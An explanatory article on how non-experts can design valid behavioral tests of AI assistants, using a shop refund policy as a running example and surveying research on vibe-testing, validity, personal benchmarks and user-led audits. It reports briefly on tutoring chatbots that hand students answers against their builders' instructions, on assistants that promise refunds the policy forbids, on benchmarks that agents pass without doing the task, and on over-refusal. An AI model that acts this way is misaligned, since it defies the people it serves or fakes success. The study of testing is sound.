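# Can non-experts write valid behavioral tests for the AI systems they rely on?

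## What a behavioral test is and what makes it valid

A behavioral test consists of a set of inputs to an AI system, a rule for judging the outputs, and a conclusion that the tester draws from the result. It requires no access to the system's code or training data. Software engineers have long tested programs this way, which they call black-box testing, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the practice to language software. In one of its tests, a commercial program that sorts opinions into favorable and unfavorable got 76.4% of simple negated sentences like "I didn't love the food" wrong.

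Chatbots let non-experts, meaning people without training in AI or in measurement, test a system by asking it their own questions and deciding from the answers whether to trust it. The answers justify that decision only if the test is valid for that purpose. Validity is the degree to which a result supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so the same twenty chatbot answers can be good evidence for one conclusion and no evidence for another. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), which applies measurement theory to scoring machine-written text, follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in arguing that the inference from a score, rather than the test itself, needs validating.

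### The four parts of a test

Suppose a shop owner relies on an AI assistant to answer customers' messages. The shop gives refunds within 30 days, with a receipt, and the owner wants to know whether the assistant promises refunds that this policy forbids. The owner has some reason to worry. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) had AI coding agents build customer-service agents from a business's records, then tested them with simulated customers. The customer-service agents built by the best configuration, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 23.9% of the simulations.

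Any test the owner devises has four parts. The cases are the inputs, each with the behavior the owner expects. The criterion is the written rule for whether an answer passes. The grader applies that rule, and may be the owner, an employee or an AI judge (a language model that grades another model's answers). The conclusion is what the owner then believes about the assistant. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides benchmarks (the standardized tests that AI researchers publish) in nearly the same way: a phenomenon to be measured, a task, a metric and a claim.

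Asking the assistant whether it follows the refund policy is the quickest test, but a nearly useless one. The assistant will very likely say yes, and one that breaks the policy every day could say the same. Asking it to recite the policy is only slightly better, because a system can reproduce a rule word for word and still give an angry customer a refund on day 45.

A better test gives the assistant realistic customer messages that it could mishandle, including cases that fall within the policy, outside it and on the borderline.

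| The customer's situation | The reply the owner expects |
|---|---|
| Bought 12 days ago, has the receipt | Offers the refund |
| Bought 45 days ago, has the receipt, says an employee already agreed | Declines |
| Bought 12 days ago, lost the receipt | Declines |
| Bought exactly 30 days ago, has the receipt | Offers the refund, if day 30 counts as inside |
| Ordered 33 days ago, parcel arrived 28 days ago, has the receipt | Depends on which date starts the clock |
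| Bought 12 days ago, has only a bank statement | Depends on what counts as a receipt |

In the test, each row becomes a message in a customer's own words, perhaps with a typo and a complaint about the kettle. The rows on the delivery date and the bank statement have no right answer until the owner decides on one. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) observes that AI researchers and practitioners appear to go directly from a loose concept to a measuring instrument, without first spelling out what the concept includes. An owner can spell this out by settling the edge cases before reading any replies.

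A test of whether an assistant promises forbidden refunds should also include customers who deserve one, because otherwise an assistant that refuses everybody would pass. *$\tau$-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a well-known benchmark, tests customer-service agents against written policies and scores them by checking whether the company's database ended up in the right state. Some of the airline tasks ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so an agent can pass them by leaving the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returns nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent running on GPT-4o passed 35%.

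More cautious models also tend to be less helpful. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models with higher scores for refusing requests tended to score lower on tests of over-refusal, which a model fails by being too cautious. A test with only forbidden requests would give the highest score to the assistant that refuses most often.

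### Existence, rate, comparison and change

What a test must contain depends on the claim it is meant to support. An existence claim is a claim that the assistant can do something, such as promise a forbidden refund. One clear failure proves it, however many good answers follow. A failure is clear if the request indisputably fell outside the policy, the reply plainly promised the money, and the owner kept a record of both. No test of this kind can prove the opposite claim, that the assistant never makes such promises, because the next message might produce one.

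A rate claim states how often the assistant shows a behavior, and people easily mistake evidence for an existence claim as evidence for a rate claim. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, criticize researchers for this too, because they present failures in specific situations as if the whole system were inadequate. People can make the same mistake with successes. Bean and colleagues describe an evaluation whose makers repeated their trials and found that the highest scores came from outputs the model rarely produced, so the model could solve the tasks but was unlikely to.

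Estimating how often the assistant fails requires a different set of cases from finding failures. The owner needs messages that resemble the shop's real traffic, and enough of them for a reliable estimate. The cases in the table would give the wrong rate because they include too many requests that are likely to cause failures. Suppose half the test messages ask for forbidden refunds and the assistant promises a refund in one in ten of those, so that it fails 5% of the test. If only one in twenty real refund requests falls outside the policy, the same assistant makes a forbidden promise in 0.5% of real requests.

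A claim that compares two systems, such as that one assistant makes fewer forbidden promises than another, is valid only if both were tested with the same cases, criterion and grader, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Even then, the claim applies only to the kinds of cases tested. Open Evals, a team that wrote an evaluation guide for the AI company Hugging Face, advises anyone who announces a winner to say only that it is "the best on these samples for this specific task".

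To say that the assistant has become worse since last month's update, the owner needs last month's answers, so the testing has to start before anyone suspects a problem. The messages must stay the same word for word, because rewording alone can change the reply (prompt sensitivity). But reusing cases can also inflate scores. Bean and colleagues discuss the example of GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math problems. Models do markedly worse on new problems of the same type, which suggests that GSM8K's own problems, or close variants, had entered training data and raised scores over the years. The same thing can happen in the shop if the owner sends the failed messages to the supplier, gets a fix for exactly those messages, and sees a perfect score the next week. The owner can guard against this by not sharing some of the cases with the supplier. Results also become outdated quickly.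 *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against extending a finding to future model generations when models change this fast.

### Where the support breaks

Educational testing has a method for checking the route from a test to a decision, the validity argument of the measurement theorist Michael Kane, and Sugawara and Tsugita adapt it to language systems. It breaks the route into six inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. In the shop they would run as follows:

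1. The test messages represent the requests that customers make (domain definition).
2. The marks record what the criterion asks for (evaluation).
3. Another batch of messages, or another grader, would produce about the same marks (generalization).
4. The marks reflect how the assistant applies the policy, and no other quality (explanation).
5. The result carries over to real conversations (extrapolation).
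6. The owner's decision to keep the assistant or switch it off makes sense in light of the result (utilization).

One bad link is enough to lose the conclusion, however good the other five are.

Construct validity, the fourth link, is whether a test measures the quality it is named after. Asking the assistant whether it follows the policy fails here because the reply shows what the assistant writes about itself, not what it does. Subtler failures are common. Suppose the customer writes on March 1 about a kettle bought on January 29, which is 31 days earlier in a non-leap year. Both an assistant that miscounts the days and one that gives in to pleading will promise the refund, so the promise alone doesn't show a lack of firmness.

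Desai and colleagues found something similar in BBQ, a widely reported benchmark for social bias. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across the 53 models, accuracy rankings on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks (difference in correlation 0.15, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This is more suggestive than conclusive, because general ability may drive scores on many benchmarks at once, as the researchers acknowledge, and "bias" may cover several unrelated things, in which case scores on different bias benchmarks need not correlate. Still, the data do not favor treating high BBQ accuracy as proof of fairness.

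Coverage is the share of the relevant situations that the cases include. A refund test in which every customer has a receipt has poor coverage because it omits customers without one. People who don't know the setting miss whole categories of situations, and so does software. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, worked with social workers in US schools who use a chatbot to prepare for meetings with teachers. A language model wrote 100 test prompts from a two-sentence description of the field and three sample prompts. None of them mentioned a child's "brainstate", a concept from the social workers' shared training that often comes up in their chatbot use. A second set, generated from a detailed template that the social workers had helped to correct, did include it. The guided set covered 23% of the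 possible combinations of people, observations and interpretations, compared with 16% for the plain set, so expert guidance improved coverage but still left out most combinations.

Reliability means that a test gives the same result when someone repeats it or another person grades it. If the owner passes the assistant's reply "I'm sure we can sort something out" and the manager fails it, the criterion is too vague to be reliable. Raw agreement between graders can mislead, because two graders who each pass 90% of replies at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore correct for chance with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which is zero for these two graders. The assistant's own inconsistency can also make one run a poor predictor of the next. Yao and colleagues found in 2024 that even agents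 using the best models succeeded in all eight of eight attempts at a retail task less than 25% of the time.

Statistical support means having enough cases to justify the conclusion. If an owner sends five messages to each of two assistants, sees one failure from the first and none from the second, and switches supplier, the difference they acted on may well be luck.

A valid test must also resemble real use. A message like "A customer purchased an item 45 days ago; is a refund permissible?" fails this requirement because no customer writes that way, and the assistant may handle a question phrased like an exam better than a customer's plea. The content has to be realistic as well as the style. The social workers in Truong and colleagues' study recognized nearly all the machine-written classroom scenes as things that happen, but several objected to scenes such as a teacher not helping a child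 open a snack bag, because they would not consult a chatbot about one isolated incident. Only someone who does the job would know this, although the judgment comes from six people in one organization.

Having a language model play the customer is easier than recruiting people, but it can make the test less valid. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports a study that compared simulated customers with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on $\tau$-bench's retail tasks. The agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were too polite and asked too many questions, and their results were less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of standard American English. Good reliability does not fix this because, as Caban points out, graders can agree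 perfectly about conversations that misrepresent the real ones.

How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes of the decision. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) rejects any universal accuracy threshold and proposes that assessors justify their evidence in light of how severe the errors are, who bears them, whether they are reversible and what the alternatives are. A shop that occasionally loses a small amount of money can act on weaker evidence than a clinic whose chatbot recommends doses of medicine.

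### Expertise in AI, in measurement and in the subject

Testing draws on three kinds of knowledge that one person rarely has. AI expertise covers how systems work and what makes their output vary. Measurement expertise covers sampling, criteria and how to draw conclusions from results. Subject expertise covers what the answers are about, such as refunds, teaching or child behavior. The shop owner lacks AI and measurement expertise but may still be the best subject expert, since only the owner can say whether a bank statement counts as a receipt.

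AI developers have the reverse problem. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 weeks spent with a university team that was building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The three developers drafted grading criteria from online guides to good practice, but found the criteria generic. "We are not experts in this domain," said the project manager, who guessed that their criteria deserved six out of ten and that teaching specialists could bring them to about nine. Nobody tested this guess. The specialists made the criteria more descriptive and caught cases where the AI judge's marks differed from their own. But they knew little about AI, found criteria hard to design and tired of repetitive grading. Their edits stayed small, partly because they could not see how rewording a criterion changed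 the judge's marks.

Subject knowledge helps most with writing the cases and setting the criterion, and much less with deciding how many cases to use or how strong a conclusion to draw. People can have this knowledge without a professional title. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), an evaluation of health chatbots in India, employed native speakers of three languages because everyday users have practical expectations that expert-only assessments often miss. In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, Matias and Price (2025) argue more generally for involving people with lived experience in designing evaluations, collecting data and interpreting results.

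### How well the experts do

Professionals mostly do not meet this standard, so it would be unfair to hold the shop owner to it. Bean and colleagues had 29 specialists review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Most (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

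Many benchmarks used convenient data, with 12.3% taking all their items from readily accessible datasets and another 27.0% taking some. Bean and colleagues explain the harm with AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles large numbers. An owner who tests an assistant on the sample questions from the supplier's brochure makes the same mistake.

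These percentages are somewhat uncertain. When a second reviewer recoded 46 of the papers, chance-corrected agreement averaged a moderate 0.524, and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. But other audits found similar problems. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Seven had flawed tasks, such as ones with shortcuts around the ability under test, and seven had scoring that could misjudge success. An agent could score 100% on one of the ten, SWE-Lancer, without resolving any tasks. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected figure for agreement between graders.

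The shop owner has one advantage over professional evaluators. Much of the professionals' difficulty comes from trying to measure broad qualities, such as reasoning, harmlessness or bias, which specialists define differently. The owner can test for something much narrower, such as whether the system promises a refund that the shop's policy forbids, and has the authority to define it. This makes construct validity and coverage easier to achieve for the shop than for a general benchmark. But a failure rate estimated from twenty of the owner's messages is no more reliable than one estimated from twenty laboratory items.

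## How people test AI systems without help

A shop owner who followed the procedure for testing refunds would settle the cases and the criterion before reading any replies. People who test AI systems on their own seldom do this. They mostly vibe-test, evaluating a model informally with their own prompts and standards. Someone types a request they care about, reads the answer, perhaps tries a rival system, and forms an opinion. This can be enough to show that a behavior can occur, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it occurs, or of what the system does in situations the prompts left out.

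### Who vibe-tests, and how

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, recruited through social media, about how they evaluate models. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Their most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing two models' answers side by side. They judged the answers mainly by correctness (92%), clarity (59%) and fit with the way they work (41%).

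The survey respondents were mostly enthusiasts with technical backgrounds: 92% used AI tools daily, 47% were AI or machine-learning experts, and another 47% were other technical practitioners. Only 6%, about three people, were non-technical, so the survey gives almost no information about how many shop owners or teachers test the chatbots they use. The 86% figure also doesn't show that benchmarks are wrong, because a model can seem better or worse than its scores if the benchmark missed something or if the person happened to try a few unusual prompts.

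The researchers also gathered 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news sites. They chose reports that described at least one concrete test and gave a subjective judgment, so the collection shows what vibe-testing looks like but not how common each habit is. They used language models to extract the individual tests, checked the results by hand, and listed the ways testers differ.

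Seven of these concern the input:

- the type of task
- its complexity
- whether it has a real-world setting
- the role or audience the tester names
- how much the prompt leaves unsaid
- how tight its constraints are
- whether it comes with reference material

An owner who pastes in a customer's rambling complaint instead of a tidy question about the refund policy has made several of these choices at once, probably without realizing it.

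Another eleven concern the output, including correctness, clarity, tone, how tiring the answer is to read, whether the model resists instructions, how it handles ambiguity, and whether it seems human. Several of these depend on the reader as much as on the answer. Two people can run the same prompt, agree on every fact in the replies, and still prefer different models without either being wrong. Any comparison of models based on such a test therefore has to specify the user and the task.

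### When personal prompts change the winner

Itzhak and colleagues used an automated version of vibe-testing to investigate whether people's own prompts add more than noise to benchmark results, since otherwise there would be little reason to write them. They wrote four user profiles, ranging from a beginner student who wants well-explained code to an advanced developer who wants efficient code and little guidance. A language model turned each profile into a list of preferences, then rewrote programming problems from two standard benchmarks to suit that user without changing the underlying task.

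Pairs of models answered each version, and AI judges compared the answers from the user's point of view. If only one answer contained working code, that answer won. Otherwise the result depended on clarity, workflow fit and five other qualities, weighted by their importance to that user. As a control, the researchers also reworded the problems without adding anything personal, for instance by putting "Perform the following task:" before them.

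The table gives the share of comparisons GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model also from OpenAI, on one of the two benchmarks.

| User profile | Original problem | Neutral rewording | Personalized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

Rewording the prompts neutrally barely changed the results, but personalizing them reversed the winner for two of the four users. After reading some of the answers, the researchers suggest that this happened because a personalized prompt states what the user needs. Given a bare benchmark problem, GPT-5.1 often replied with a concise solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote a long, tutor-like answer that suited a beginner better. When the prompt included the beginner's needs, GPT-5.1 became more competitive on clarity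 and tone. Its win rate for the beginner against the older GPT-4o rose from 9% to 94%. Not every model was affected this way, and the larger of two Qwen3 models won 54% of the beginner's comparisons with either kind of prompt.

The experiment covers only coding tasks with a single request and a single reply. The researchers invented the four main users and added two profiles based on real people's public posts as a limited check. The judging is a bigger weakness. Six graduate students compared a sample of the answers. They agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on 24 comparisons that used the original problems, but agreement was low on the only eight that used personalized prompts, and the researchers call that result inconclusive. The evidence for the reversal therefore comes almost entirely from AI judges. In the matchup shown in the table, two of the three judges were the competing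 models themselves, and GPT-5.1 had also written the personalized prompts. Trends were mostly similar when a Qwen model wrote the prompts, so favoritism in the rewriting probably doesn't explain the reversal, but this check doesn't resolve the doubt about the judging.

Even so, the result is a good reason for people to test with requests worded as they would normally write them, and to be wary of adopting whatever did best in someone else's test.

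### What non-experts do when researchers watch

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of non-experts, dates from the early days of chatbots built on large language models. Its participants, who had no AI training, used a prototype tool to design a chatbot through written instructions. The tool supported systematic testing, but the participants tried things as they occurred to them. They tended to conclude from one success that an instruction worked, or from one failure that it never would, and they expected the model to interpret instructions the way a person does.

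People may test worse than usual in a laboratory session with an unfamiliar tool. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 87 educators in higher education over a much longer period and with more at stake. The educators took an online course on AI and built 214 chatbots for their own work, such as tutors and assistants that answer questions about a syllabus. The platform kept every conversation, so the researchers could compare what the educators tried with what users later did. A language model labeled all 17,407 messages, and its labels agreed reasonably well with a human coder's on a sample (kappa of 0.71).

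The educators had more help than most non-experts, because the course taught them to evaluate AI answers. Their testing was still light:

- The median educator held three conversations with their own chatbots.
- For 61% of the chatbots that got any testing, all of it took place within a single day.
- Builders explored 39% of the chatbots casually, with prompts like "teach me something", and ran a small number of purposeful tests on another 29%.
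- Only 14% of the chatbots went through repeated rounds of testing and revision.

These findings match the 2023 laboratory study. But Xiao and colleagues also found that, among the 36 chatbots that reached real users, those whose builders had tested more did not fail less often (a correlation of 0.05). With so few chatbots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4, so the study may have missed a moderate benefit. Builders may also have tested the most difficult chatbots most, which would hide a benefit.

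The researchers' explanation is that the educators tested the wrong things. The educators' conversations with the chatbots they built had already covered 91% of the routine kinds of request that users later brought to each one. Users also made 23 kinds of adversarial request, counted separately for each chatbot, in which they tried to get something the chatbot should withhold. The educators had tried only six of these (26%).

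The most damaging example was students asking for the answer to an exercise. Chatbots giving away answers made up 38% of the failures that users met, compared with 4% of those that builders met. In 92% of these cases, the educators who built the chatbot had already instructed it not to give direct answers, but they mostly had not checked whether it complied. Users tried to extract answers from eight chatbots, and builders had tested for this on only two.

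People who know their subject well may still test too narrow a range of situations. A teacher trying out a tutoring chatbot tends to play the cooperative student they have in mind. A shop owner could make the same mistake by playing a polite customer who has the receipt. Such a test can provide evidence of how the assistant treats polite customers, but the owner would learn more by playing impolite customers in the next ten messages than by playing more polite ones.

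### How people look for bias

Personal experience can also lead testers to problems that specialists overlook. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) studied how 23 everyday users look for harmful behavior in search engines and social media. The work dates from 2020 and 2021, before chatbots were common. Participants searched Google Images while thinking aloud, kept a diary for 14 days, and then discussed some of their findings in group workshops.

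Participants drew their search ideas largely from their own lives. One looked up pictures of maids because of a film about Black domestic workers, and another tried "gamer" after talking with a partner about how male-dominated the hobby is. They usually spotted the biases the researchers had in mind and often added others. For example, the researchers had chosen weddings because the results showed mostly Western, Christian ceremonies, and participants also noticed the lack of disabled people.

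Participants submitted 160 diary reports, 74 from ordinary use and 86 from deliberate searching. Only 77 described the problem as both harmful and related to an algorithm, so such reports need a lot of sorting before anyone can count them. The figure doesn't measure the participants' accuracy, because the researchers had encouraged them to submit cases they were unsure of and paid them for up to six reports.

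Participants disagreed about what bias is. Some thought a search for professors that returned mostly white men would be fair if most professors are white men, while others thought accurate data could still pass on an injustice. They also disagreed about what was on the screen. One person looking at results for "beautiful woman" said that every race was represented, and another saw nobody with a different skin tone. Seven participants reasoned in a circle, assuming that search results reflect reality and then using them to learn about reality. A written criterion would have shown which question each person was answering, though it would not have settled the moral disagreement.

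Ten participants said they found it hard to tell whether a bias existed. "It was just a feeling," one said. Working in groups helped them see what information was missing. When a report claimed that YouTube recommended mostly men's videos about game design, a workshop group asked about the user's search history, gender, age and advertising settings, any of which might explain the pattern. Researchers have since developed more structured methods for audits led by non-experts that build on this benefit of group work.

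Image search also displays dozens of results in a grid, which DeVos and colleagues observed makes patterns easy to see. A chatbot normally gives one answer at a time. If someone asks it for a story about a nurse and the nurse is a woman, they would have to ask many more times to see as many results as one page of images shows.

### What people infer from one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports an experiment on how people form a general opinion of a language model from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

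For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to one did not change anyone's estimate of how it would do on the other, because people could see that the questions were unrelated, as with one about a television comedy and one about arithmetic. When people did generalize, their judgments followed patterns that a small language model trained on them could partly predict. According to this model, a wrong answer has a 46% chance of changing someone's estimate for another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. A wrong answer to an easy question also tends to lower expectations for a hard one, while a right answer does little to raise them.

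*Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) describes "performance anthropomorphism", the assumption that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. People who assume this conclude that an agent that fails an easy task has low ability and will fail harder ones too. That is a sensible way to judge a person, but language models do not reliably follow the human order of difficulty. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reports on an experiment by Vafa and colleagues in which participants predicted quite well whether a person who got one question right would get a related one right, but did much worse when the answers came from a language model.

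Vafa and colleagues give examples from Llama-2, a model released in 2023. It kept track of three friends swapping positions in a soccer match, then failed a nearly identical problem. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy correctly but could not tell which of two simple actions was clearly wrong. Newer models may well get these particular questions right, but with any model whose abilities are uneven, a tester can wrongly assume that one correct answer means the model will get related questions right.

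Because of this, a more capable model can serve its users worse. Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

where t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it does not, and h is the share of people's use that goes to that question. An ordinary benchmark fixes the shares in advance. In real life they depend on what people believe the model can do.

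Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who correctly sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will get everything right. If the same user concludes that the second model is good at all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of questions in the three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong.

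To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored people's predicted beliefs about eight of them. For each question the score is

y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b),

where b is the person's belief that the model will be right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α sets how much wrong answers matter. A value of 1 suits someone who would use the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and a value of 99 suits someone who wants to be 99% sure. After adjusting the scores to run from 0 to 1, the researchers found that GPT-4 came first of the eight in the relaxed setting, with 0.569, and last in the strict one, with 0.379. People expected too much of it where mistakes were costly.

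The strict ranking calls for caution, because the best of the eight models scored only 0.392 on it. The trained model also predicted the beliefs behind the scores, each from one observed answer to an exam-style question. Nobody measured what people conclude after trying twenty requests of their own. Even so, an assistant that handles a complicated delivery dispute well may still miscount 30 days, so the shop owner has to test the counting separately.

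### A forum's plan for ten questions

Some non-experts do plan their tests in advance. On August 9, jroehl (2026) posted *Proposal* on the conservative American forum Free Republic, suggesting that a small committee of members compare ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and other chatbots. Members would propose questions and settle on 10 to 12. They would put each question to every system in exactly the same words, save the exact replies with any refusals and citations, and compare them in a side-by-side table.

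The plan avoids several of the errors described above. The committee would not ask a chatbot whether it is biased, because the answer is predictable. It would choose all the questions before seeing any answers, so nobody could keep adding questions until one gave the hoped-for result. Using the same wording for every system removes one reason for their answers to differ, and saving the replies lets other people check the conclusions. According to the post, evidence against the members' own assumptions would be just as interesting.

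Its best idea is the symmetry test, which checks whether a chatbot applies the same standard when political identities are reversed. The committee could ask whether a senator who hid a gift from a donor should resign, once with a Republican senator and once with a Democrat. An invented senator would be better than two real ones, since swapping real politicians changes the facts along with the party. A clear difference between the answers would be much better evidence of bias than a single answer that seems slanted to a reader.

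The number of questions is a problem, however. The post lists ten things to test, including political framing, symmetry, standards of evidence, disputed history and refusals. Symmetry and framing (whether an answer changes with how an issue is presented) each need two versions of a question, and the other eight need at least one question each. Testing each quality only once already takes 12 prompts. If a chatbot does badly on the only history question, the committee cannot tell whether it is bad at history or knows little about that one event.

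The post argues that ten well-chosen questions could reveal more than 100 ordinary ones. This may be true for showing that a chatbot can be biased, but not for estimating how often it is. The post also proposes writing questions to make the systems "uncomfortable", but the answers to such questions are weak evidence of how the systems behave in ordinary use.

The plan also does not include repeated runs. Suppose a chatbot recommends resignation at random half the time, regardless of the senator's party. A single run of the symmetry test would still find a difference between the parties half the time. Asking each version of the question several times would show whether the difference persists.

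The largest gap is that the committee sets its questions in advance but never sets a rule for judging the answers, since the last step is only to "examine the differences". In the senator example, the committee could decide beforehand that a chatbot fails if it recommends resignation more often for one party than for the other by some stated margin. Without such a rule, members can decide after reading the answers which differences count as bias. The post suggests that a forum moderator settle disputes. That would produce a decision, but a moderator and a committee drawn from one political community may share the same blind spots. The participants who judged image searches by their own idea of bias also had blind spots.

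One item is also the kind of question the plan was meant to avoid, namely which sources each system considers authoritative and why. The chatbot would reply by describing itself, whereas the citations in the saved answers would show which sources it used.

Another member replied that the answers might reflect the questioner more than the AI, since a system could adapt to each user. If members test different chatbots from their everyday accounts, differences in the answers may be due to who tested each one. The committee could reduce this risk by using new accounts with no stored history or personal instructions, and by recording each system's version and settings.

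### A specialist's personal benchmark

Specialists vibe-test too, but some of them turn their private questions into repeatable tests. In *My benchmark for large language models* (2024), the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini published nearly 100 tests taken from his own conversations with chatbots. He mostly asks models to start a programming project, change existing code, or find facts that are hard to look up with keywords. The tests cover those needs, with questions worded as plainly as in daily use.

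Taking test cases from past conversations solves much of the coverage problem, because nobody has to imagine what the user might ask. It works less well when other people will use the system, as with the educators' chatbots. The shop owner would need customers' old messages rather than the owner's own.

Each test also includes its pass criterion as a short piece of code. For example, one test prompts the model to write a C program that draws an American flag. The benchmark runs the program and sends the picture to a second AI model with a prompt to identify the flag's country. The first model passes if the second model's reply contains "United States" or "USA". Anyone can repeat the test on a new model without deciding again what counts as success.

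An explicit rule can still be flawed. The simplest test asks for a "hello world" program and checks the output for exactly those words. Read literally, the rule would fail a working program that prints "Hello, World!", because of the comma. In another test, a model turns film titles into emoji and then has to guess the titles from the emoji, so a failure could come from either step. Writing the rule down lets other people find and correct such faults, which they cannot do with an impression.

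Carlini calls the collection "a benchmark for me" and says it doesn't measure general ability. Carlini also doesn't care whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or memorized it. That is reasonable for someone who only wants the same answer again, but riskier for someone choosing a model to handle new questions, because the tests are public and a later model may have been trained on them.

Most of this method requires no knowledge of AI. A non-expert can collect real requests, write down what a good answer must contain, and limit the conclusion to their own use. Software now exists to help with each step. Grading is harder to copy, because a computer can run a program and check its output, but deciding whether "I'm sure we can sort something out" promises a refund takes judgment.

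## Audits led by non-experts with a structured method

People left to themselves tend to test a system lightly and judge it by impression. Researchers have therefore tried giving non-experts the method that professionals use, the algorithm audit, in which someone queries a system repeatedly from outside in order to draw conclusions about how it behaves in general. Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning AI Auditing*, divide an audit into five steps. For the shop whose assistant handles refund requests, they might look like this:

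1. Form a hypothesis, such as that the assistant gives in when customers say an employee already agreed to the refund.
2. Design inputs that can test it, such as 30 late requests, each written once with that claim and once without.
3. Run the tests with the same settings and save every reply.
4. Analyze the replies by marking and counting them.
5. Report the result to someone who can act on it.

A vibe-test can stop after finding one wrong answer, but an audit is meant to support a conclusion about the whole system, so it needs many inputs that vary systematically. Some users organize audits spontaneously on social media, but in the studies described here, researchers supplied the method and often the software.

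### Fourteen teenagers and a TikTok filter

In the summer of 2024, Morales-Navarro and colleagues ran a two-week workshop at a science center in the northeastern United States for 14 teenagers aged 14 and 15. The teenagers audited the image model in Effect House, TikTok's tool for making filters. The model uses a written prompt to alter a photo of a person.

In the first week, the teenagers designed filters and audited each other's in small groups. Each group ran only about 30 tests on average, too few for strong conclusions. In the second week, the researchers had everyone work on a single audit.

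The audit began with an hour of free play. One teenager noticed that the model had turned a dog into a cat. Another, whom the researchers call Kayden, tried two prompts on the same photo of a Black woman. "Tennis player" produced a White woman, and "basketball player" produced a Black man. The group agreed to pursue this, and the lead facilitator drew on several of the teenagers' ideas to propose the hypothesis that the model reinforces gender and race stereotypes about occupations.

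The teenagers then listed occupations, drawing on stereotypes they knew and on their own families. They tested 25, including rapper and nail technician, which the researchers had not seen in any expert-led audit. Each occupation appeared in four prompts, such as "a tired carpenter" and "a carpenter with friends", and the teenagers ran each prompt with 12 photos that the researchers had supplied. That made 1,200 tests (25 × 4 × 12), or 48 pictures per occupation. The teenagers used the same settings for every test and put every output into a shared spreadsheet.

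The participants split into small groups for the analysis and together covered 13 of the 25 occupations. Most groups reported their results in TikTok videos, and one made a slide presentation. One participant wanted to tell Effect House's developers about the results, and another wanted to tell teenagers who use the filters without knowing how they work.

### How close their figures came

Three of the researchers then marked the 1,200 pictures themselves, to check whether the teenagers had reached credible conclusions.

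| What the pictures showed | Teenagers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenters as men | 91.7% | 94% |
| Rappers as masculine | 96% | 96% |
| Rappers with facial hair | 95% | 100% |
| Fast food workers as feminine | 80% | 75% |
| Nail technicians as feminine | 87% | 75% |
| Priests as men | 100% | 83% |
| Judges as women | 100% | No figure given, probably 75% or less |

Most of these figures are close to the researchers'. If the group that analyzed carpenters marked all 48 pictures, its count differs from the researchers' by one picture (44 against 45). The comparison is less direct for nail technicians, because the teenager counted pictures that looked more feminine than the original photo, while the researchers counted pictures that looked feminine.

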